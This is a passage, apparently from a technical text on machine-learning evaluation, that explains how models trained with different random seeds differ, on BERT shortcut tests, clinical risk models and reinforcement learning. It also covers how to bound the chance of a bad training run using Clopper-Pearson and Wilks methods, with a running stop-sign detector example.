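Results on ObjectNet also show why agreement on individual images should be measured separately from accuracy. The fifty ResNet-50 models had accuracies within a few tenths of a point of each other on ObjectNet, but two of them typically gave different answers on 50.9% of its images, compared with 16.0% of ordinary photographs.

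Language models can differ even more sharply. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test set called HANS, built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This usually works on ordinary data but fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%. For sentences with a phrase such as "behind the manager" in the middle, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

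According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models relying on word overlap and those using grammar lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The 100 runs therefore reached different solutions, not noisy versions of one. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining it from scratch five times and fine-tuning each version twenty times. Ordinary accuracy stayed within a point, but accuracy on the stress tests again varied widely. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered.

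A seed study can also miss a failure completely. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 models on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply "The senators helped the managers". The models scored between 0% and 4% on cases like this, and the spread is tiny because every run has the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such shared failures, which come from a mismatch between the training data and the task, from underspecification, where some runs behave well and others badly. Only underspecification shows up in the spread between runs, so a report has to give the level of each score along with its variation.

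### One patient, many risks

Doctors treat one patient at a time, so a medical model's estimate for each patient matters. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which a model's risk estimates can be stable: the average over a population, the whole distribution, subgroups, and individuals. They simulated a population in which one measurement predicted an illness and ten others were noise. They fitted a model to each of 1,000 random samples of 100 people, then applied all 1,000 models to the same new people. Each model's average risk estimate mostly fell between 42% and 58%, around a true value of 50%, but the estimates for one person whose true risk was about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%.

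More data made both average and individual risk estimates more stable, but individual estimates improved more slowly. With 5,000 people per sample, the average risk mostly stayed between 49% and 51%, while a person at 50% risk could still receive an estimate about ten points too high or too low. Riley and Collins saw the same contrast in records of 40,830 heart-attack patients. Models fitted to the full set were very stable, but when models were fitted to only 300 randomly chosen patients, someone with an estimated 50% risk of death within 30 days could receive an estimate anywhere from 10% to 80% from a refitted model.

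These models differ because of their training data, not their seeds. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the two causes by training each kind of model 100 times on new samples and 100 times on fixed data with new seeds. They used simulated patients and the same heart-attack records, and tested every model on the same 10,000 people. For neural networks with far more weights than training examples, changing only the seed made individuals' predicted risks vary about as much as changing the data did. In the simulation with 5,000 training examples, every kind of model had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%, including logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose individual predictions were much steadier than the neural networks'.

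Miller and Blume also measure how often a decision changes. If a doctor treats everyone above some risk threshold, the decision flip rate for a patient is the share of pairs of models that fall on opposite sides of it. When k of B models put the patient above the threshold, the rate is

2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)).

If 10 of 100 models place a patient above the threshold, that patient's flip rate is 18%, and it reaches its maximum of about 50% when 50 models do. The rate stays near zero for someone far from the threshold even if the estimated risk varies a lot between models, so the paper reports the width of the risk range separately.

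The choice of method can matter as much as the seed. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted several kinds of model to 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Logistic regression and a neural network both scored 0.84 at ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect. But at a treatment threshold of 2%, the regression detected 98% of the 1,146 real clots and the network detected 82%, a difference of about 180 patients.

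### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan makes the most serious argument against worrying about differences between seeds. As the previous section described, he found that true accuracy barely varied between 60,000 small image classifiers. To test whether the best runs would also do well on other images, he split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points, so retraining until the score improves would gain almost nothing.

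His explanation is that the runs disagree where the question is hard. Jiang and colleagues had observed in 2021 that repeated trainings are calibrated as a group: among the images that 30% to 40% of the networks label "cat", 30% to 40% really are cats. Suppose there are two classes, and a share q of the runs chooses class 1 for some input. Calibration means that class 1 is right for a share q of such inputs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

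q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Two randomly chosen runs also give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), so models from a calibrated procedure disagree exactly as often as they err. Jordan shows that the same is true for more than two classes. The variance of a single answer between runs is q(1 − q), half the error rate. If true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the score on n test items is therefore about (error rate)/(2n). Jordan checked this formula on 511 two-class tasks made from the same small photographs, and it fitted almost perfectly.

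On this view, no run is better than another. Runs disagree on inputs where the training procedure is unsure, its uncertainty is well calibrated, and the expected number of errors is the same whichever model goes into the car. Jordan also found that errors on different images were almost independent across runs. If that held everywhere, it would protect subgroups too, because no run could be systematically worse than the others in rain, and a nine-point gap like the one between A and B would practically never occur.

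The argument depends on calibration, which is often observed but not guaranteed, and which Jordan himself calls largely a mystery. It can be checked by comparing the runs' disagreement rate with their error rate. The ResNet-50 models of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary photographs but were wrong on 24.1%. The BERT models disagreed on 6.9% of ordinary examples but were wrong on about 16%, and all 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, although some of those labels are doubtful. In both cases the runs shared more mistakes than they would have if calibrated, so their agreement overstated how likely they were to be right. Jordan's finding that average accuracy is stable still holds, since each group's scores on ordinary data stayed within about a point.

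It also needs the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the training data. The stress tests don't meet that condition. The true accuracy of Jordan's own ImageNet classifiers varied much more on sketches than on photographs. The classifiers also varied more on ObjectNet, by 0.179 points, close to the 0.2 that D'Amour and colleagues measured with a different network. Jordan describes the variation as harmless only from the perspective of the training distribution.

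Finally, the argument concerns average harm, and calibration over all inputs does not guarantee calibration in rain. Models A and B disagree on 120 frames and each misses 120. Calibration predicts this equality, but A misses four times as many signs as B in wet conditions. If half of a customer's driving were in heavy rain, A's score would fall to 93% while B's would stay at 97%.

The evidence that models' accuracy on subgroups varies without any change in the inputs is weaker than the evidence from stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type. Accuracy on small groups varies by chance, so they shuffled the skin-type labels among the patients many times to measure how much. Accuracy varied more than chance easily explains for only one of the four skin types they tested, which had 798 cases (p = 0.03). Four tests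 would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time, and they call the finding exploratory. The evidence was stronger for ten retinal-image models, but only on images from a type of camera missing from the training data (p = 0.007).

### Reporting the spread for each condition

An overall score is an average of the scores in each condition, weighted by how common the condition is, so variation in rare conditions has little effect on it. If rain makes up 10% of the frames, a standard deviation of 5 points in the rain score contributes only 0.5 points to the overall score. Even that contribution can cancel out if runs that do worse in rain do slightly better in clear weather. Between A and B, a nine-point difference on the tenth of the frames with rain is exactly offset by a one-point difference in the other direction on the rest.

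The carmaker should evaluate all twenty models separately in rain, at night, on partly hidden signs and in every other condition its safety case mentions. For each condition it should report the number of test frames, the mean, the standard deviation and the worst run. McCoy and colleagues did this for the thirty kinds of sentence in HANS, where the overall average would have hidden both the 0% to 66% range and the failure of every run on passives. The carmaker should also report how often pairs of models give different answers. Shuffling the condition labels, as in the skin study, helps distinguish real differences between models from the noise of a small group.

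The team has to choose the test conditions based on what it knows about the road, because results on different stress tests are only weakly correlated, so consistent results in fog give little reason to expect consistent results in glare.

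## Averages and intervals from a handful of runs

Once the carmaker has twenty scores for each driving condition, it can average them and report the average with an interval. The methods for doing this with few runs come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Researchers in that field found early on that a single run was very weak evidence of performance.

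### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward in one episode, such as one game.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent generates its own training data. An image classifier gets the same photographs in every run, whatever mistakes it makes. An agent that makes a chance mistake early goes on to meet different situations and learn different things, so a small random difference has another way to grow. Repeated runs also take a lot of computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical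 Precipice*, estimate that five runs on each of some fifty Atari video games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a standard algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread within the groups, gave p = 0.0016. Two groups from one distribution should differ that much only about once in 600 tries. Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over the whole of training and showed only one split, so the experiment shows that five-run averages can mislead in this way, but not how often they do.

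They also counted the runs in seven well-known papers. None reported more than nine, most reported five or fewer, and two reported only their best few runs.

### The interval for a mean

Suppose a team has n scores with mean x̄ and standard deviation s. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the procedure's true mean is

x̄ ± t · s/√n.

The standard error, s/√n, is the typical distance between the mean of n runs and the true mean. The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the team knew the true standard deviation, but the team has to estimate it from the same few runs, so t is larger when n is small.

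| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.2 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. Beyond ten runs, halving it again takes three to four times as many.

Whether three runs are enough depends on the size of s. The image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so three runs would locate their mean accuracy to within about 0.6 points. In reinforcement learning, the spread can be a large fraction of the score itself. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports five runs of a well-known algorithm on HalfCheetah, with a mean return of 3,523 and a standard deviation of 1,341. The interval is 3,523 ± 1,665, a margin of almost half the mean.

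Many papers report the mean plus or minus one standard error, as Henderson and colleagues do in their main tables. Readers may mistake this range for a 95% interval, but it contains the true mean only about 58% of the time with three runs and about 66% with ten.

The t-interval also describes only the mean. It shrinks towards zero width as runs are added, even though individual runs vary as much as before. For readers who care about individual runs, Patterson and colleagues describe the tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of all runs, such as 90%, at a stated level of confidence.

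In the carmaker's twenty runs, the one bad score raises the standard deviation to about 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 96.5 ± 0.6, or 95.9% to 97.1%. The whole interval lies above the 95% bar, although one of the twenty models scored below that bar. The confidence level is also only approximate, because the scores don't follow a bell curve, with nineteen bunched together and one far below.

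### Comparing two procedures

A team that wants to know whether a new training procedure beats the old one has to decide how many times to run each. If both procedures have standard deviation σ and the team trains n models with each, the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

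Power is the chance that the test detects a difference δ that really exists. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n), which gives

n ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each procedure, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. With five runs each, a team can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Detecting the gap of 0.17 points between the two name-finding programs that Reimers and Gurevych reran would take about 25 runs of each.

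The 5% in such a test is meant to be the chance of reporting a difference where none exists, but the true rate can be higher. Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five seeds on HalfCheetah, both run with the same program. Two methods still found a significant difference between the groups. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564, excluding zero.

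The bootstrap here resamples scores with replacement, as the studies of data variation resampled training examples. A computer draws thousands of resamples and takes the mean of each, and the middle 95% of these means form the interval. To compare two groups, it resamples both and subtracts one mean from the other. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it treats a few scores as if they were the whole population. With three runs, the interval for a mean is the range from the lowest score to the highest. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

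Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap falsely found a difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test did so somewhat more than 5% of the time. They recommend using Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 5% and avoiding the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The exact rates will not carry over because they come from one algorithm on one task, but the bootstrap's weakness with few runs follows from how it works.

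A team can also plan too few runs, because the formula for n needs σ, which teams usually estimate from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues calculated that five pilot runs can easily give a standard deviation 40% too low. A team hoping to detect a difference of 0.9σ with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, would then plan 7 runs of each procedure when it needs 17. A two-sided test needs about 20. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula prescribes.

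### Pooling runs from many tasks

Few laboratories can afford 20 runs of everything. Agarwal and colleagues looked for methods that work with 3 to 10 runs, using the fact that research benchmarks usually contain many tasks. Their main example is a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most papers reported the median score across games from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small sets of runs to see what medians those papers might have reported. The medians varied so much that estimating them precisely took 50 to 100 runs.

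Their alternative, the interquartile mean, first puts all games on one scale, where a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the remaining 130. A single game with an enormous score can dominate a plain mean but not the interquartile mean. The median is not sensitive enough, since it can stay the same even if nearly half the games score zero, whereas the interquartile mean falls sharply.

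Agarwal and colleagues compute intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, they draw ten runs with replacement from that game's ten, so every resample contains all the games in equal proportion. They take the interquartile mean of the 260 resampled scores, repeat this 50,000 times and keep the middle 95%. They checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found the intervals reliable from about ten runs per game and too narrow with three. Without pooling across games, more runs were needed. An ordinary bootstrap for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games 30 were not enough. A carmaker with one detector and one requirement has nothing to pool, so the single-game result is the relevant comparison.

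They also recommend a performance profile, a curve that gives for every threshold τ the share of all scores above it. With M tasks, N runs per task and x as the score of one run,

F(τ) = (1/MN) Σ 1[x > τ],

where the sum goes over every run on every task. The curve keeps the low scores that the interquartile mean throws away. For the carmaker's twenty models, its height at τ = 95% is 0.95, the share of runs that cleared the bar.

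"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes comparing two algorithms X and Y by the probability of improvement. On each task, every run of X is compared with every run of Y, with a win for X counting 1 and a tie ½. The results are averaged over all pairs and then over tasks. The measure ignores the size of the win. On a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, a number of published improvements scored only 50% to 70%, where 50% means that neither algorithm is more likely to win.

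In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) doubt that bootstrap intervals are reliable at the sample sizes researchers use. (This is not the Jordan who trained 60,000 image classifiers.) They ran eight algorithms in 14 small environments, about 334,000 times per pairing, and treated the resulting score distributions as the truth. From these they drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pairing, and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values. The failure rate fell to the intended 5% at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments. With the weighting that needed only 10 runs, the intervals were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. They advise against relying on the bootstrap with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, and estimate that finding the best of several similar algorithms can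 take 1,000.

The figures of ten runs and 100 runs conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues tested the interquartile mean of one algorithm at a time. Jordan and colleagues tested plain means and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. They chose the plain mean because someone who wants an algorithm that works reliably on every task needs a measure that includes the low scores. A safety engineer has the same reason to prefer the plain mean, and so needs the larger number of runs.

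### Runs that the average leaves out

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The mean return was about −425, but most agents got about −450 and some got about −250, so the mean described hardly any of them.

On another task, about 5% of DQN runs did far worse than the rest. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of these bad runs, which makes the estimated mean too high and the standard deviation too low. In one such sample, four kinds of interval missed the true mean. Only the sample Bernstein interval, which makes almost no assumptions about the distribution, contained it. But that interval is so wide that separating DQN from a rival algorithm would have taken up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues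 judged about 20 runs enough to reveal the spread in this case, though 20 runs would still miss a 5% group 36% of the time.

Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test, while Patterson and colleagues default to the bootstrap after looking at the distribution. For rare failures, the choice hardly matters because neither method can account for a bad run that is missing from the sample.

The interquartile mean makes this worse by removing the bad runs that do turn up. Patterson and colleagues saw a few DQN agents fly off into space in a lunar landing task, and a few in another task learn to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. They think the interquartile mean suits collections of tasks, some trivial and others nearly impossible, but that dropping failed agents on a single task hides the algorithm's defects. On the carmaker's twenty runs, the interquartile mean would discard the five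 lowest scores and give about 96.8% whether one model had failed or five.

A test's setup can also hide failures. Many simulations stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, which limits how badly a stuck agent can score. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps on the valley task. With the same learning algorithm, the 200-step limit raised the mean and greatly reduced the spread between runs.

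### Spread between runs and spread between trials

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) propose measuring reliability alongside average performance. They measure variation over time within one training run, between training runs, and between rollouts of one fixed policy, which are separate trials of the agent after training.

In each case they compute dispersion and risk. For dispersion they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For risk they use a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk:

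CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score that a share α of outcomes falls below. CVaR is therefore the average of the worst α of outcomes. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the carmaker's twenty scores is the score of the worst model, 91.0%. The interquartile range would not register that model at all.

These figures describe the training procedure when computed across training runs, which makes them relevant to a process claim, and describe a single frozen agent when computed across its rollouts, which makes them relevant to a model claim. For the stop-sign detector, a rollout corresponds to one approach to a sign with the shipped model, and the CVaR across approaches would measure the model's performance on the worst ones.

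Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robots, then gave every final policy 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the best median returns, which were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, including the spread between runs, but both ranked low on the measures taken after training. A training procedure can therefore produce agents that have similar average scores but are each erratic from one rollout to the next. These rankings only compare the algorithms with each other, so a low rank doesn't mean that an algorithm fell below a fixed standard. The study also tested four algorithms on 60 Atari games with five runs per game, which is very few for measuring rare bad outcomes, since the worst 5% of five runs is just the worst run.

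Some researchers now use these measures in applied work. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports the interquartile range across training runs and the CVaR across rollouts of each trained policy, for agents that defend computer networks. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses dispersion and risk to compare agents that choose measures against an epidemic, because mean rewards could not separate the algorithms. It then combines dispersion and risk into one reliability score. This loses some information, since Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another.

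Coakley and Gundersen describe three to ten runs as typical in 2026, which is close to the numbers that Henderson and colleagues counted nine years earlier, though two papers cannot establish what most researchers do.

### A mean above the bar

Apart from the measures of risk and the performance profile, these methods help researchers judge whether one procedure is better than another on average. Safety requirements seldom depend on that comparison. The stop-sign requirement, for example, applies to the one detector in each car, not to the average of twenty detectors.

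The carmaker's interval for the mean, 95.9% to 97.1%, lies above the required 95%, but this doesn't show that every detector would meet the requirement. Suppose that good runs always score 96.8% and bad ones 91.0%, as in its study, and that 30% of all runs are bad. The mean is then 0.7 × 96.8 + 0.3 × 91.0 = 95.06%. With enough runs, the whole interval for this mean would also lie above 95%, even though three in ten detectors would fail the requirement.

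## Bounding the chance of a bad training run

A claim that a training procedure reliably yields adequate detectors depends on how often a run turns out badly. If S is the score of a fresh run and τ is the performance bar, the run failure probability is

β = Pr[S < τ].

A procedure with a higher mean score can fail more often, so the mean does not determine β. A procedure whose runs all scored between 95.2% and 95.8% would have a lower mean than the carmaker's but no failures.

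Some engineers subtract two standard deviations from the mean and check that the result still meets the required score. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of runs fall below that point. For other distributions the share can be as high as 20%, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The sample used to estimate the standard deviation also has to include some bad runs. With all twenty of the carmaker's runs, the rule gives 96.5 − 2 × 1.3 = 93.9%, which is a fair warning that a run could go badly. But if one run in twenty is bad, a team that trains only five models has a 77% chance of seeing no bad run, in which case its figure would probably meet the required score.

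### How scores spread in practice

In each of 186 experiments, Coakley and Gundersen trained 100 models, changing only the seed. The models classified images or forecast time series such as road traffic and weather. They tested 122 of the resulting score distributions for a bell-curve shape and rejected it for 71: 12 of the 28 from image classification and 59 of the 94 from forecasting. The test wrongly rejects about one true bell curve in twenty, so even 12 of 28 is far more than expected by chance. The departures from a bell curve were mostly mild for images but substantial in 37 of the forecasting cases.

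They also counted bad outliers, meaning runs that were worse than the worse quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. A bell curve would give about 0.5 bad outliers per hundred runs. The image classifiers trained from random weights averaged 1.0, and the forecasting models averaged 2.83.

Average performance was a poor guide to the gap between the best and worst runs. For images, Coakley and Gundersen found no significant correlation between the two after correcting for multiple tests. For forecasting, the correlation was 0.42, so average error accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the gap. The smallest forecasting model had a competitive average and a narrow spread, but it still produced the most bad outliers. An outlier is bad only compared with other runs of the same model, and may still be good enough to use. To measure failures, a team has to set a minimum acceptable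 performance and count the runs that fall below it.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose a team makes N independent runs and k of them fail. The number of failures follows the binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson worked out in 1934 how to turn such a count into a bound. Their upper bound U is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with a small probability δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ,

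where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. If the true β were larger than U, a result this good would have a probability below δ. A team that reports "β is at most U" is therefore wrong in at most a share δ of such studies, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

With no failures, only the j = 0 term remains, so (1 − U)ᴺ = δ and

U = 1 − δ^(1/N).

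If N independent training runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on β, the probability of a bad run, is roughly 3/N for larger N. For five clean runs, the exact bound is 45%. To show with confidence 1 − δ that β is at most ε, a team needs N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε) runs with no failures.

| Failure probability to support | Confidence | Failures allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
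| At most 10% | 90% | 0 | 22 |
| At most 10% | 95% | 0 | 29 |
| At most 5% | 95% | 0 | 59 |
| At most 5% | 95% | 1 | 93 |
| At most 5% | 95% | 2 | 124 |
| At most 1% | 95% | 0 | 299 |
| At most 1% | 99% | 0 | 459 |

Larger studies that allow a failure or two are often the better choice. A procedure that fails in 1% of runs is well within a 5% tolerance, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 runs and one allowed failure, and to 87% with 124 runs and two.

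For the carmaker, N = 20 and k = 1, and the equation at 95% confidence is

(1 − U)²⁰ + 20U(1 − U)¹⁹ = 0.05.

At U = 0.216 the two terms are about 0.008 and 0.042, which add up to 0.05, so the bound is about 22%. The team saw 5% of its runs fail but can claim only that the true failure rate is no more than about 22%. If all twenty runs had succeeded, the bound would still have been 14%.

The team can't keep adding training runs until the bound looks good, because every look at the data brings another chance of error. It has to fix the bar, the tolerance and the number of runs beforehand, or split δ between planned looks. It also has to count every run, including any it would rather discard. The bound covers failure on the 4,000 test frames, not on real roads.

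### Why nuclear engineers run their codes 59 times

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a closely related method that fixes the share of runs and finds the score, whereas Clopper and Pearson fix the score and bound the share of runs below it. The lowest of N scores lies above the worst 5% of the distribution only if all N runs avoided that 5%, which has probability 0.95ᴺ, or 4.8% at N = 59. So with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all runs would score no lower than the worst of the 59. Engineers call that worst score a 95/95 tolerance limit.

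Nuclear engineers use these limits when they simulate accidents, for example to check whether the metal cladding around the fuel would get too hot if a large coolant pipe broke. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a value from each, run the simulation and repeat. The highest temperature in 59 simulations is a 95/95 limit. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German safety institute GRS introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, describes the 59-run version as common in the industry and notes that the US regulator has accepted many methods of this type. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing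 regulation.

The limit from 59 runs is conservative but imprecise. Hallee drew 10,000 sets of 59 values from a normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and the highest value in each set averaged 2.313, about 41% above that percentile. Using the fourth-highest of 153 values cut the excess to 21%, and Hallee recommended that version for a test reactor in Idaho. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that the method isn't repeatable, because new sets of runs can give considerably different maxima. This is true, and half the time, a second set of 59 will have a higher maximum than the first. The variation doesn't invalidate the 95% guarantee, but it gives an analyst a reason to repeat the study and keep the more convenient answer.

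Much of this carries over to training. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011), in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*, point out that the number of simulations depends only on the chosen percentile and confidence, however many inputs are uncertain. Similarly, the carmaker can bound its failure probability without knowing whether the initial weights or the data order matter more. Training is simpler in one respect, because the training software defines the distribution of the initial weights and shuffles, whereas nuclear analysts have to choose and justify a distribution for each input.

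The interpretation carries over less well. The simulations all describe one reactor whose exact condition is unknown, so the limit covers what might happen in that plant. Training runs produce different detectors and the carmaker installs only one, so its bound describes the training procedure rather than the installed detector. The number 59 also follows from choosing 95% coverage and 95% confidence, which suited nuclear regulation. A procedure that fails once in twenty runs may be acceptable if the team tests every model before release, but may be unacceptable if a pipeline retrains and releases models unchecked.

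### What fine-tuned models' documentation leaves out

People who share fine-tuned language models almost never report how often training fails. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed model cards, the documents published with models, on the sharing site Hugging Face. The survey covered the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned models in October 2026 and a random 200 of the next 4,900. Four of these 300 models had no card. In the random group, 65% of the cards listed the training settings and 56% gave the seed, usually 42, the software's default. Only three cards reported results from more than one training run, and no card in either group reported a failure rate.

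Choi and colleagues then measured how badly the usual summaries can mislead. They fine-tuned nine language models, with 110 million to 14.8 billion weights, to detect whether an answer to a question is made up. Each model learned from 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, giving 36 training procedures, which they call "model recipes". They ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They scored each run by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on made-up ones, so guessing gives 50%. They required a score of at least 70% and allowed up to 10% of runs to fall short.

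Most of one training procedure's 59 runs scored about 97%, but 12 fell below the threshold, several of them near chance. The mean was 88.4%, although almost no run scored close to that.

The table shows what happens if a reader approves a procedure whenever a given summary looks good enough. For the last column, Choi and colleagues repeatedly split each procedure's runs at random, used 29 to decide whether to approve the procedure, and checked the other 30.

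| Reader approves if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Of these 59-run approvals, more than 10% of runs failed | Approvals where more than 10% of the checking runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clears the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median clears the bar | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Bootstrap lower limit for the mean clears the bar | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations clears the bar | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
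| Observed failure rate is at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound (90% confidence) is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

More than half of the procedures that a reader would approve based on the mean failed too often. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean worked well with 29 or 59 runs. With five runs, a reader using this rule would approve 16 procedures, five more than with the full data, because small samples often contain no collapsed run.

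The figures in the last column are noisy. Choi and colleagues calculate that an acceptable procedure, with a true failure rate of 8%, would still show a rate above 10% in about 22% of such checks. The gap between 8.9% and 0.6% therefore partly reflects borderline procedures that a reader was right to approve. Because the bound is cautious, it supported only nine of the twelve procedures whose observed failure rate was within the tolerance. The other three had three to five failures each, too many for 59 runs to show that their true failure rate was within the tolerance.

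Choi and colleagues propose that publishers add a "recipe card" to the model card. It names the base model, the data, the settings and the test set, and then states:

- the bar, the tolerance, the confidence level and the number of runs, all fixed before training, and who chose them
- who accepted that risk for the deployment
- how many runs the publisher made, how many failed, and the score of each
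- the upper bound, and a verdict of "established" if it is within the tolerance or "not established" if it isn't

Their example card, for BERT-base trained on 500 examples, records no failures in 59 runs and an upper bound of 3.8% on the failure rate at 90% confidence. It also lists every score, so a reader can apply Wilks's method. The lowest score was 79.8%, so with 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs of this procedure would score 79.8% or higher.

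A procedure that is "not established" may still be good. One with no failures in ten runs needs more runs, whereas one with 12 failures in 59 needs to be changed. With Mistral-7B, a model of about 7 billion weights, Choi and colleagues cut the share of failed runs from 21% to 2% by training longer at a lower learning rate, letting the training adjust more of the network and changing the prompt. A changed procedure needs its own count of failures, and so does an old procedure on new data. The BERT-base procedure that never failed in 59 runs missed the same bar in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. Those runs were also shorter, at 75 training steps instead of 120, so the new data may not explain the whole difference.

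Whether a run counts as bad depends heavily on the bar. None of the 59 runs of one RoBERTa-base procedure scored below 50%, but 24 scored below 55% and 46 below 70%. Choi and colleagues suggest that a card can include a separate bar for each group of inputs, so that a run fails if it misses any of them. The carmaker could do this for rain, night and partly hidden signs, and a model that did well overall but poorly in rain would then fail.

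A publisher benefits from a favorable card, and outsiders cannot confirm that it counted every run. But an auditor who can repeat the training can check the reported rate with a few new runs. If the true failure rate were 3.8%, two or more failures in five new runs would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

### When only a few runs are affordable

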